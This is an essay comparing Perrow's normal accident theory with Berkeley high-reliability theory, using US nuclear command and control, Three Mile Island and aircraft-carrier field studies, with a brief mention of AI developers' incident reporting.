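# Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory tested on nuclear command and control, with lessons for AI developers' self-assessment

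## Nuclear command and control, and the dispute about its safety

Nuclear command and control is the arrangement of people, procedures and equipment through which a government controls its nuclear weapons. It has to carry the head of state's order to use them and keep anyone else from using them. The United States has run such a system day and night since the 1950s, and for more than three decades it kept bombers loaded and crewed for takeoff within minutes. Organization theorists have disagreed since the 1980s about how safe that was. Some hold that a system this complicated and this fast will sooner or later fail badly, whatever its operators do. Others have observed organizations that ran equipment with as little room for error for years with almost no serious failures, and think they can explain the success. In the early 1990s, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against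 declassified American military records and mostly agreed with the first view.

### The parts of the system

Only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. The rest of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system exists to inform that decision, carry it out and stop anyone from bypassing it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across several services and commands, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034.

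Missile warning begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then detect the missile itself. Because the two instruments respond to different physical effects, a hot spot on the Earth's surface that fools the satellite should not fool the radar. The military calls this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". There is little time to compare their readings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an investigation by two senators for the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes and said only that the time for missiles fired from submarines "could be short".

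In 1980 the data went to four command posts: the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and an alternate post in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles fed all four directly. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so a duty officer in the Pentagon had two separately computed displays of any submarine attack. This is an example of redundancy, the use of duplicate parts, people or checks to keep a system safe or working when one of them fails. Data from the other sensors reached the other three posts only through NORAD.

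People then had to decide what the data meant, in up to three steps. A missile display conference joined the duty officers of the four posts. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order early measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had ever called one when Hart and Goldwater wrote. The equipment has changed since, but the Department of Defense still relies on both the sensors and the judgment of NORAD's commander to assess a missile attack on North America.

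Orders travel over land lines, undersea cables, radio and satellites to bomber crews, submarine crews, and missile crews in buried launch control centres. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, liked to say that "without communications, all I command is my desk", a remark recorded in the command's official history, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991). If an attack destroyed the fixed command posts, aircraft would take over. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can carry the president and the secretary of defense. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles itself if the launch control centres cannot.

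### Strategic Air Command and NORAD

The US Strategic Air Command (SAC), set up in March 1946, operated the bombers and land-based missiles. Its planners feared a surprise attack that would destroy the bombers on the ground. On 1 October 1957 it began to keep some of them on alert, with bombs loaded and crews close by, ready to take off within 15 minutes. That year about 11 per cent of its 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers, or roughly 250 aircraft, stood alert. The share reached a third in 1960 and a half in July 1961. B-52s also flew with nuclear weapons aboard, a practice known as airborne alert. SAC was not allowed to announce these flights until January 1961, and then it had to call them "airborne indoctrination training".

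The Strategic Air Command (SAC) put its first intercontinental missile on alert in October 1959, and by April 1964 it had as many missiles as bombers on alert. From February 1961 it also kept a command post in the air, nicknamed "Looking Glass", with a general aboard who could take over if the headquarters in Nebraska was destroyed. From 1960, SAC's commander also directed the staff that prepared the national nuclear war plan, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified documents. SAC took its bombers off alert in September 1991 and was later succeeded by the new U.S. Strategic Command.

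NORAD is a joint command of the United States and Canada. Its computers and command post were inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, in a complex that began operating in 1966. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes its mission as warning of bomber and missile attack, controlling the two countries' air defences, and tracking every man-made object in orbit. In a missile attack, NORAD would judge what was happening and SAC would have to act on that judgment.

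Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep those two jobs apart, since people would do both under extreme pressure and each calls for different considerations. In practice, SAC had taken over operating the warning sensors, another Air Force command ran the communications equipment, and a third developed the replacements, so NORAD had to interpret data from equipment that others managed. Hart and Goldwater called this one of their more disturbing findings, though they saw no evidence that it had contributed to the false warnings of June 1980. They also defended SAC's power to send crews to start the engines of armed bombers on an early indication of attack, even before anyone had confirmed it, because the bombers would have only minutes to escape.

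### Near-misses, false warnings and secrecy

A near-miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. Whether it could have is a matter of judgment, so people who agree on every fact of an event may still disagree about whether it was a near-miss.

A false warning is an indication of attack when no attack is under way. Some start when sensors correctly detect something harmless, because the satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch and so also pick up much else. Others start with faults in computers or communications equipment. In 1979, by Hart and Goldwater's count, officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, the figures were 2,159 and 69. Only four events in that year and a half led to a threat assessment conference. Equipment faults were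 rarer. NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that such faults sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, because nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

Organizations that do record such events usually write an after-action report, which software companies call a post-mortem, explaining what happened, why, and what they changed. These reports often contain details recorded nowhere else, but their writers may have colleagues or superiors who look bad in them. In-house histories can have the same weakness. In a history published in 1991, SAC's historians wrote that alert operations ran "without incident" until a B-52 hit a tanker over Spain in January 1966. Five years before that collision, a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs had broken up over North Carolina. Perhaps the historians defined "alert operations" narrowly enough to exclude that accident, but a reader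 who had only their book would have no reason to ask whether they had left anything out.

Secrecy limits who can ask questions. Classification restricts a document to people whom the government has cleared and who need it for their work. Compartmentalization divides the secret material further, so that even a cleared officer sees only the part that concerns his own job. In *Implementing Change*, an essay on American intelligence agencies, the political scientist Amy Zegart describes how this secrecy worsens a problem that any large organization has, which is that specialized units find it hard to understand one another's work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called that problem "structural secrecy" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

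Zegart borrows an example from the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond that shows how much the divisions matter. Nine analysts watch for terrorist activity, three in each of three bureaus. A bureau chief passes on a concern only if at least two of his three analysts share it, and the director alerts the president only if at least two of the three bureaus raise it. Suppose that five of the nine analysts are worried. If the bureaus are divided by region, three of the worried analysts may be in one bureau and the other two in separate bureaus, so only one bureau raises the alarm and the president is not alerted. If the same nine analysts are instead grouped by type of terrorist group, two bureaus may raise the alarm, and the president is then alerted on the same information.

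She writes about intelligence, so applying her work to nuclear forces is an inference, but the conditions are much alike. A weapons crew that learned something from a mishap could not simply share it with crews in other commands. Overseers also worked under restrictions. Hart and Goldwater prepared a classified version of their report alongside the public one, and GAO's 1980 review of the warning system was secret.

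### The record and its two readings

No American nuclear weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and nobody anywhere is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority. The Pentagon's own list, *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980*, covers 32 accidents, none of which set off even a partial nuclear detonation. In some of them, the weapons' conventional explosive detonated. Reese, who compiled the Pentagon's material for a military course on the medical effects of nuclear weapons, counted only two accidents that scattered radioactive material widely, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland.

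Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, trace the Pentagon's count from 17 accidents in the first public list of 1968 to 27 in 1977 (the Pentagon's introduction gives 26 for that year) and 32 in 1980. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013) says the explosion of a Titan II missile in Arkansas in September 1980 prompted the final list. Apart from that explosion, most of the additions were old accidents that the Pentagon had not described in 1968. Maggelet and Oskins think the count is still short, since it omits four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, at least two of which the Pentagon told the press about at the time. The list also omits false warnings, because it covers only accidents to weapons.

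In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan contrasts an apparently excellent safety record with a series of "close calls" he found in formerly classified archives, some from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In December of that year, President Kennedy gave the Strategic Air Command a plaque for its perfect record of flight safety on airborne alert during the crisis.

One can read this history as proof that the organization works, since something always caught the error in time, or as a run of luck. Both readings appeared after the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because trained people had recognized the bad data and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO wrote the next year that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature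 reactions". GAO had compared its data with the Senate's report, so the dispute was hardly about what had happened.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory behind the pessimistic reading in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He wrote there, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," a line Little (2019) uses to sum up his view in *High reliability organizations*. Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable, though rare, where the parts of a system interact in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads too fast to stop.

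The other side began with field studies by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They spent time with organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that could have failed catastrophically many times but had not. Sagan named their conclusions high-reliability theory. He noted that these researchers recognize that people are not perfectly rational but think a well-designed organization can make up for their failings.

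Sagan studies nuclear strategy, and his book used the American arsenal to test which theory did better. In a 1995 conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, he gave three reasons for siding with Perrow: extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several to fail together, one failure quickly leads to others, and self-interest inside the organization hinders learning from near-accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), writing as engineers, do not accept a choice between the two schools. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they argue that the Berkeley findings carry over poorly to complex, high-risk systems and that safety needs a different approach that treats the system as a whole.

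No accidental nuclear war has happened to settle the dispute, so everyone argues from indirect evidence. Perrow reasons from how systems are built, and the Berkeley researchers from what they saw people do at work. Others calculate how much protection an extra safeguard adds, or ask what a run of years without a nuclear accident can prove. Sagan's evidence comes from archives, which hold only what was written down and later released. Official panels have inspected nuclear units and published some of their findings. The newest evidence comes from companies, including AI developers, that investigate their own incidents and decide what to publish.

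## Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow mostly studied power in organizations until 1979, when he wrote a paper for the President's Commission on the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that he soon decided power did not explain the accident. The usual approach at the time was to look for a failed part or a careless operator, then add training and backups. Perrow came to think that in some systems these measures would never be enough to prevent every accident.

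Perrow starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail. Engineers therefore install backups and alarms, which deal with nearly every failure that happens alone. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures happen together and affect each other in a way that nobody planned for. If the system also gives people no time to work out what is going on, the trouble spreads. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, not because it happens often. He writes in *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition), "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

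### Complexity and coupling

Systems are prone to these accidents when they are "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled". Perrow used the two terms interchangeably in his first article on the subject, but his book treats them as separate properties.

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists eight signs of it:

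- unrelated parts stand close together;
- one component serves several others, so that its failure disables them all;
- subsystems connect to one another;
- operators cannot easily substitute other materials or people;
- effects feed back to their causes;
- controls affect several things at once, and one another;
- operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings;
- nobody fully understands some of the processes.

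In a linear system, by contrast, the parts are spread out, each control does one job, and a worker can see what has gone wrong. An assembly line is linear even if it makes something as complicated as a fighter aircraft.

An accident on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows how parts of a system can affect each other just because they are close together, even if nobody designed a connection between them. On the Mississippi, the ship scraped a sunken wreck that the charts showed in the wrong place. Oil seeped from the damaged tank into the pump room next door, where the heat thinned it. It then leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

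In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads fast and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow writes that processes in such a system cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers, backups and substitutes are those the designers provided beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. A university, for example, can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision the next term.

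Perrow combined the two properties in a chart. These are some of the systems he placed on it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, continuous processing of drugs or bread | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, government agencies with many goals |

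Early warning belongs at the top right of Perrow's chart because a missile's flight time sets the pace and officers have to infer an attack from indirect readings. Perrow's theory concerns unfamiliar combinations of failures, and he did not expect every disturbance to cause trouble. He thought that the constant stream of harmless warnings had probably given the crews well-practised responses.

### Three Mile Island

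In the reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, water in a primary loop ran through the core under high pressure and passed its heat to a secondary loop, where water boiled to drive the turbine. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, describes what happened on 28 March 1979. Perhaps a cupful of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary water, and this probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps. With the pumps stopped, the secondary loop no longer carried heat away.

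Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had closed the valves on the pumps' pipes two days earlier, and nobody had reopened them. An operator checked and saw that the pumps were running. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted him to the closed valves.

The reactor then shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction, but the fuel went on producing heat, as it does for days. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened to let water out of the primary loop. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, while a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed. Engineers had added this light after an earlier failure of the valve, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close.

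All four failures (the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light) came within thirteen seconds. Perrow argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

About a third of the system's water escaped through the relief valve over 140 minutes. As the pressure dropped, water in the core turned to steam, but no instrument measured the water level there. The operators watched the level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds half water and half steam and cushions changes in pressure. That level was rising, which suggested that the system had too much water. Pumps had come on to inject more, and the operators throttled them back, as they had been trained to do, to keep the tank from filling up. A full tank cannot absorb shocks, and the pipes may then break. With less water going in, the core overheated.

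The other evidence available was poor. The operators could normally have checked the relief valve using readings from its drain pipe, but the valve had leaked for weeks, so those readings were unreliable. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. The computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. By the end, over half the core had melted.

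NORAD's equipment sent out false attack data in 1980, and Perrow saw the same flaw there as in the relief-valve light. NORAD's staff knew what they had told the equipment to transmit, but had no display of what it transmitted.

### System accidents and component failures

Perrow calls Three Mile Island a system accident, one in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an anticipated sequence. When a dam gives way, for example, everyone understands what is happening, even if nobody can stop it. Component failure accidents are far more common. Piccard reports Perrow's estimates for the roughly 3,000 event reports that American nuclear plants filed each year. About 10 per cent described accidents and the rest minor incidents, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents.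 That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless.

The definition depends on the word "anticipated", and some people had anticipated Three Mile Island. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes two warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same kind stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also throttled back the injection pumps. Their reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the valve in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo stalled in the customer service division. Months later, an engineer asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler and got an offhand reply to the effect that there was no problem. The second warning came from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley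 Authority, who described almost exactly how such an accident would unfold. The regulator and the manufacturer both had his report before the accident.

Perrow replies that a warning stands out only after an accident. The regulator received about 2,000 event reports a year and had no reasonable way to analyse them, and the manager had other urgent work. This is a fair defence of the operators, who could not have kept every memo in mind, but a weaker one of the manufacturer, whose own engineers had picked out this warning and kept asking for an answer.

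### Control and blame

Tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of management. When events move fast and in a fixed order, decisions have to come from the top, because only people there can see the whole system. But when failures combine unexpectedly, the people closest to them need the freedom to act, because only they can make sense of them. Perrow thinks an organization can hardly do both at once, if it can at all, and that managers tend to choose central control because they like it. He finds no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

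Nuclear forces are an extreme case. The president's sole authority over the weapons calls for strict central control, yet a duty officer may have a few minutes to judge whether a strange reading is real, and written rules can't cover every such reading.

Perrow expects investigators to blame the operators after an accident. The President's Commission criticized nearly everyone involved in Three Mile Island but named the operators' "inappropriate actions" as the major cause. The Essex Corporation, an outside consultant to the nuclear regulator, concluded that the human errors came from poor equipment design, information, procedures and training.

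One reason to blame operators is that training them better costs less than rebuilding the plant. Liability also gives owners a reason to call an accident a freak event or, failing that, an isolated fault that they have now fixed. Babcock & Wilcox described Three Mile Island as an isolated fault, involving one failed valve and operators who did not follow procedure.

Hindsight also distorts the judgment. No one investigates an operator who breaks a rule and saves the plant, so investigators mostly see the rule-breaking that failed. They also rarely visit plants that had the same faults but no accident, which would show whether those faults were enough to cause one. After the accident, the experts reversed their advice and told operators to keep the injection pumps running. Within months this proved dangerous at another plant, and they moved the instructions back toward the old ones. The same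 caution applies to the military's own accident reports.

### What Sagan added

Sagan applied the theory to nuclear forces and gave two of its elements more weight. The first was bounded rationality, the social scientist Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited information, time and attention. James March and others developed it into the "garbage can" model, in which an organization matches problems with solutions almost at random while people join and leave. Suppose an officer writes a rule to deal with an unusual fault and is then posted elsewhere. His successor may drop the rule or apply it to a problem it does not fit. Such an organization will produce combinations of failures that nobody intended, even if every member is competent.

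Sagan's other addition was the self-interest of groups inside the organization. It hindered learning, made training in the nuclear forces ineffective, and sometimes led people to draw the wrong lessons from accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow accepted both additions as an extension of his theory, a further reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable.

This reason is somewhat different, though, because people can change what a group gains by hiding its mistakes, whereas no instruction can stop a relief valve and a warning light from interacting in an unforeseen way. *Normal Accidents* itself gives an example. American pilots and air traffic controllers had not supported a reporting programme that the aviation regulator sponsored in the late 1960s. In 1975 a new one began under NASA's supervision, with immunity for those who reported except in extreme cases.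 It drew more than 4,000 reports a year, and Perrow was struck by how candid they were. He wished that nuclear power and shipping had a similar programme.

Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, notes that critics have found the technological determinism of Perrow's book too narrow to explain the social side of accidents. Sagan's additions partly answer that criticism, but they also make the word "inevitable" harder to defend.

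### The engineers' objection

Perrow sorted technologies by how much harm they could do and how costly they would be to replace, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Dulac and colleagues think this too pessimistic, because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can make a system safer by using less hazardous materials, removing unnecessary parts or loosening the links between them, and these methods often reduce complexity. Engineers can also limit the damage from accidents they did not foresee, for example by equipping ships with lifeboats.

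In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) applies this to nuclear weapons. She credits the absence of accidental detonations to simple mechanical devices and three principles. Roughly, isolation keeps stray energy away from the detonators, incompatibility requires an arming signal unlike anything an accident would produce, and inoperability ensures that a damaged weapon cannot work.

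The charge that Perrow considered only redundancy is too strong, at least for his later work. His 2001 article recommends decoupling, smaller operations and redesign, and in 2012 he argued for dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one would not spread. Even his book explains how air traffic control became safer by reducing both complexity and coupling.

The main disagreement is over how much is lost by simplifying a system. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Perrow expects a large loss of efficiency. Leveson herself concedes that simplification alone might mean giving up more of a system's goals than its leaders would accept, so she combines it with better methods of analysis.

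For nuclear forces, the trade-off between safety and readiness depends on the part of the system. Safer detonators need not slow a launch, although they must still work when wanted. Warning systems are harder to make safer, because no redesign on the ground can lengthen an incoming missile's flight. The United States loosened the coupling when it took its bombers off alert in 1991, but the bombers then needed longer to take off.

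Leveson also thinks that Perrow's theory leaves out accidents that can happen when every part works, since his system accidents begin with failures. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, the deployment of its legs produced a spurious signal, as expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. In another case, a Navy pilot in a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. An antenna was in the way, so the software switched to a missile in a better position, which was live. Extra copies of these parts would not have helped, because each part had worked as its designers intended.

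### Whether the theory can be refuted

By Perrow's own account, many of the best-known disasters do not support his theory. In 2001 he reviewed the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and decided that none was a system accident. People had made large mistakes, and all four were avoidable. He later said the same of Fukushima, where the plant's owner had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In 1984 Perrow had expected a major nuclear plant disaster within ten years. Chernobyl happened two years later, but it was not the kind of accident his theory describes.

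Prompted by Bhopal, Perrow cites an American government estimate that 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years had the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because the wind, the time of day or the nearby population was different. A serious accident therefore usually needs further bad luck before it kills thousands, and many serious accidents may happen during a long period without a catastrophe.

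By 2012 Perrow defined a normal accident strictly, as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe but an unexpected interaction of failures brings the system down anyway. Three Mile Island hardly fits this definition. Perrow himself had written that people at all levels of the company "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents", and in 1981 he noted that three auxiliary pumps had been out of service for two weeks, against federal regulations. He would answer that an accident was bound to happen eventually even with the best of efforts. That may be true, but an accident at a badly run plant is poor evidence for it.

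It is also hard to say what evidence would count against Perrow's theory. Since he gives no general accident rate, a long quiet period does not contradict it. His chart relies on judgment, and his judgments have changed. His book describes mining as slightly more complex than linear, while the 2001 article lists it among the linear systems. If a dangerous system stays safe for decades, a defender can always decide that it was less complex or less tightly coupled than first thought. Sometimes that is correct. Air traffic controllers, for example, do keep aircraft well apart, and anyone can check the rules. But unless systems are classified before their accident records are considered, the theory cannot be proved wrong.

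Some of Perrow's claims were testable, and one partly failed. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near-accidents at American nuclear plants in the next five years, though the count depends on the definition of "serious". When computers rolled over to the year 2000, many failures occurred but stayed isolated. Perrow admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than many people, himself included, had thought, and suggested that his theory fits single systems such as a plant or an aircraft.

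The most promising test Perrow mentions is a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker, who found a way to measure complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants. Perrow reports that their results supported and even extended his theory, though he is not a neutral judge. The study would be hard to repeat on nuclear arsenals, because there are few of them and governments keep most of the records secret. Historians can still look for the mechanism in released records by asking whether small failures combined, whether safeguards caused problems of their own, and whether anyone learned from what happened.

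## Field studies of organizations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley noticed that some organizations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory had led them to expect. They had concluded from the existing literature that organizations running dangerous, fast-moving technology were bound to fail sooner or later. But most of that literature came from studies of accidents, so the Berkeley group decided to watch what people in such organizations did on days when nothing went wrong.

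### Who studied what

Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps, Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts was an organizational psychologist. In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, Bourrier (2011) explains that the three deliberately chose organizations they already believed to be reliable and never meant to test a large sample to see which qualified. They began with the federal air traffic control system, the power operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, USS *Enterprise* and USS *Carl Vinson*. They later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon.

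The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*, which people from the other two organizations also attended. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the researchers soon found formal interviews and questionnaires of little use, because both assume that the researcher already knows roughly what is going on. On the carriers, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge, and they typed up notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that in that time they followed the two ships under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Bourrier, who admires the work, finds that the group never described its methods in much detail.

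In a typical deployment of six to eight months, a carrier's crew made 8,000 to 10,000 arrested landings, in which a cable stretched across the deck catches the aircraft's tailhook. On the *Carl Vinson*, the newer of the two ships, Rochlin and colleagues found nobody who could recall any reportable incident in the first 70,000 landings.

### How the carrier crews worked

One officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco's airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where aircraft take off and land at the same time and crews refuel them with the engines running. Many of the people doing this were about twenty years old. Half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed about every forty months.

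A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations and emergencies, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. The hierarchy returned when the pace slowed. Senior officers watched and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations at once if he saw a danger. His superiors might criticize his judgment later, but they did not penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. If the researchers' account is accurate, carriers combined central and local control, which Perrow thought an organization could hardly do.

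Protecting a sailor who raises an alarm is easier than rewarding one who admits his own mistake, because the danger behind an alarm may be someone else's fault. Rochlin and colleagues mention incentives for reporting successful innovations but describe none for reporting one's own errors. An organization that investigates itself needs people to admit their mistakes at least as much as it needs them to raise alarms.

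The researchers paid particular attention to overlapping checks. Before each landing, crews had to set four engines that controlled the arresting cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft could pull the tailhook out, and one set for too light an aircraft could let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, people in two other places repeated the settings, and as many as a dozen people listened in. Experienced crew members reacted almost instantly to anything that sounded wrong, even though they did not follow every word.

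In April 1987, the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing, which meant about a million engine settings. The ship had no record of a setting error that had cost an aircraft. Veterans estimated that the whole American fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million. At that rate, a ship would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing a million settings without a serious error, so the *Enterprise*'s record is no reason to think it did better than the rest of the fleet.

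The crews also kept no record of wrong settings that someone caught in time, because these were not reportable. The checks may have saved many aircraft, but nobody could say how many, or whether crews were making more mistakes than before.

Rochlin and colleagues also describe the ship as "one gigantic school". Almost everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and long-serving chief petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. Constant turnover, which damages many organizations, brought in newcomers who questioned old routines. The researchers thought this guarded against complacency. Manuals helped less because they mostly warned against past errors and did not explain how to run the whole ship smoothly.

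To save money, the Navy shortened one carrier's training period before deployment by two weeks. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the evaluators adjusted their procedures to compensate. The crew succeeded, but the researchers wrote that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

### From field notes to five principles

The Berkeley group did not set out to advise anyone. Rochlin later wrote that "making things work better" had not been the reason for their visits. Karl Weick, an organization theorist who joined them early on, went further. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew up five principles for managers, which Little explains in *High reliability organizations*:

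- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small anomalies as possible signs of larger trouble and learn from near-misses.
- Reluctance to simplify: managers do not file a strange event under a familiar, harmless heading, as NASA's managers did when foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia*.
- Sensitivity to operations: leaders know what happens in the daily work.
- Commitment to resilience: the organization keeps enough skill and resources to recover when something fails.
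- Deference to expertise: the people who understand a problem have the authority to deal with it.

Little points out that this list does not emphasize several things that other writers consider essential, including redundancy, safety training, a high priority for safety among top managers, and a safety executive who is independent of production. These tend to cost money or take power away from someone. A manager can adopt a watchful attitude without paying for a second crew to check the first, so a company could sincerely endorse all five principles and still lack much of what the researchers saw on the carriers. Roberts is unhappy that "high reliability organization" has become a marketing label.

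### The conditions for high reliability

The researchers set limits on their findings. In a 1991 article, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", that leaders put both performance and safety first, and that people throughout the organization agreed on these priorities. The technology also changed slowly enough for people to understand it well.

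Rochlin and colleagues told their Navy readers that flying safely at the existing pace had a minimum cost, because carriers needed experienced chiefs and enough time at sea. Rochlin's 1993 list of defining criteria, which Roberts reproduces, adds outside pressure. Society lets such an organization operate only if it stays reliable, and people notice and criticize declines in safety or service almost immediately.

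American nuclear forces met some of these conditions. They had large budgets and trained constantly. But outsiders could hardly criticize a mistake that the Air Force had classified. And the officers who watched for a missile attack had never seen a real one, whereas a carrier crew practised landings thousands of times in a deployment and saw the result each time.

### The engineers' objections

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that the Berkeley group studied comparatively easy cases. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the airspace into sectors with limited connections and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can also delay landings or divert aircraft. If these systems are loosely coupled, their good records do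 not contradict Perrow's theory.

This is convincing for air traffic control, and Rochlin and colleagues noted that civil controllers stay far from the limits. It is less convincing for carriers. The 1987 article describes events on deck that moved too fast for anyone to consult a superior, and it holds that nobody on or off the ship could know all the tasks and their order. An effort to enter details of the *Carl Vinson*'s operations into a computer had shown that writing them all down was nearly impossible. That sounds like interactive complexity. Perhaps the crews understood each machine almost completely, as La Porte and Consolini wrote, but nobody understood the ship as a whole.

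Leveson and colleagues also argue that a carrier in peacetime has no goal that conflicts with safety, because its purpose is to train and it can cancel flights in bad weather. Most organizations have to weigh safety against other goals. Before the *Columbia* accident, for example, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for finishing the International Space Station.

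The Berkeley group's evidence shows that goals on a carrier conflicted. The Navy shortened the training period to save money, and the *Enterprise* later ran aground on a rock off San Diego. Dulac and colleagues cite this accident as a sign of what combat stress does to a crew, but Rochlin and colleagues suspected that a demanding peacetime exercise, which combined parts of two usual ones, had contributed to it. They also called the Navy a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to admit, until very late, that it was not ready. This evidence weakens both the engineers' claim that no other goal competed with safety in peacetime and La Porte and Consolini's claim that everyone agreed about safety.

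The engineers' point about the sailor's power to stop landings seems stronger. He can only decide to stop a landing, which is almost always safe because there is usually little other traffic around the ship. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come dangerously close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot and any single controller may not know enough to prevent this, so someone has to change the procedures or the runways. Giving authority to the person closest to the danger works best where that person has a safe option and can recognize it. An officer warned of a nuclear attack may have no safe option, since believing a false warning or dismissing a real one could be disastrous.

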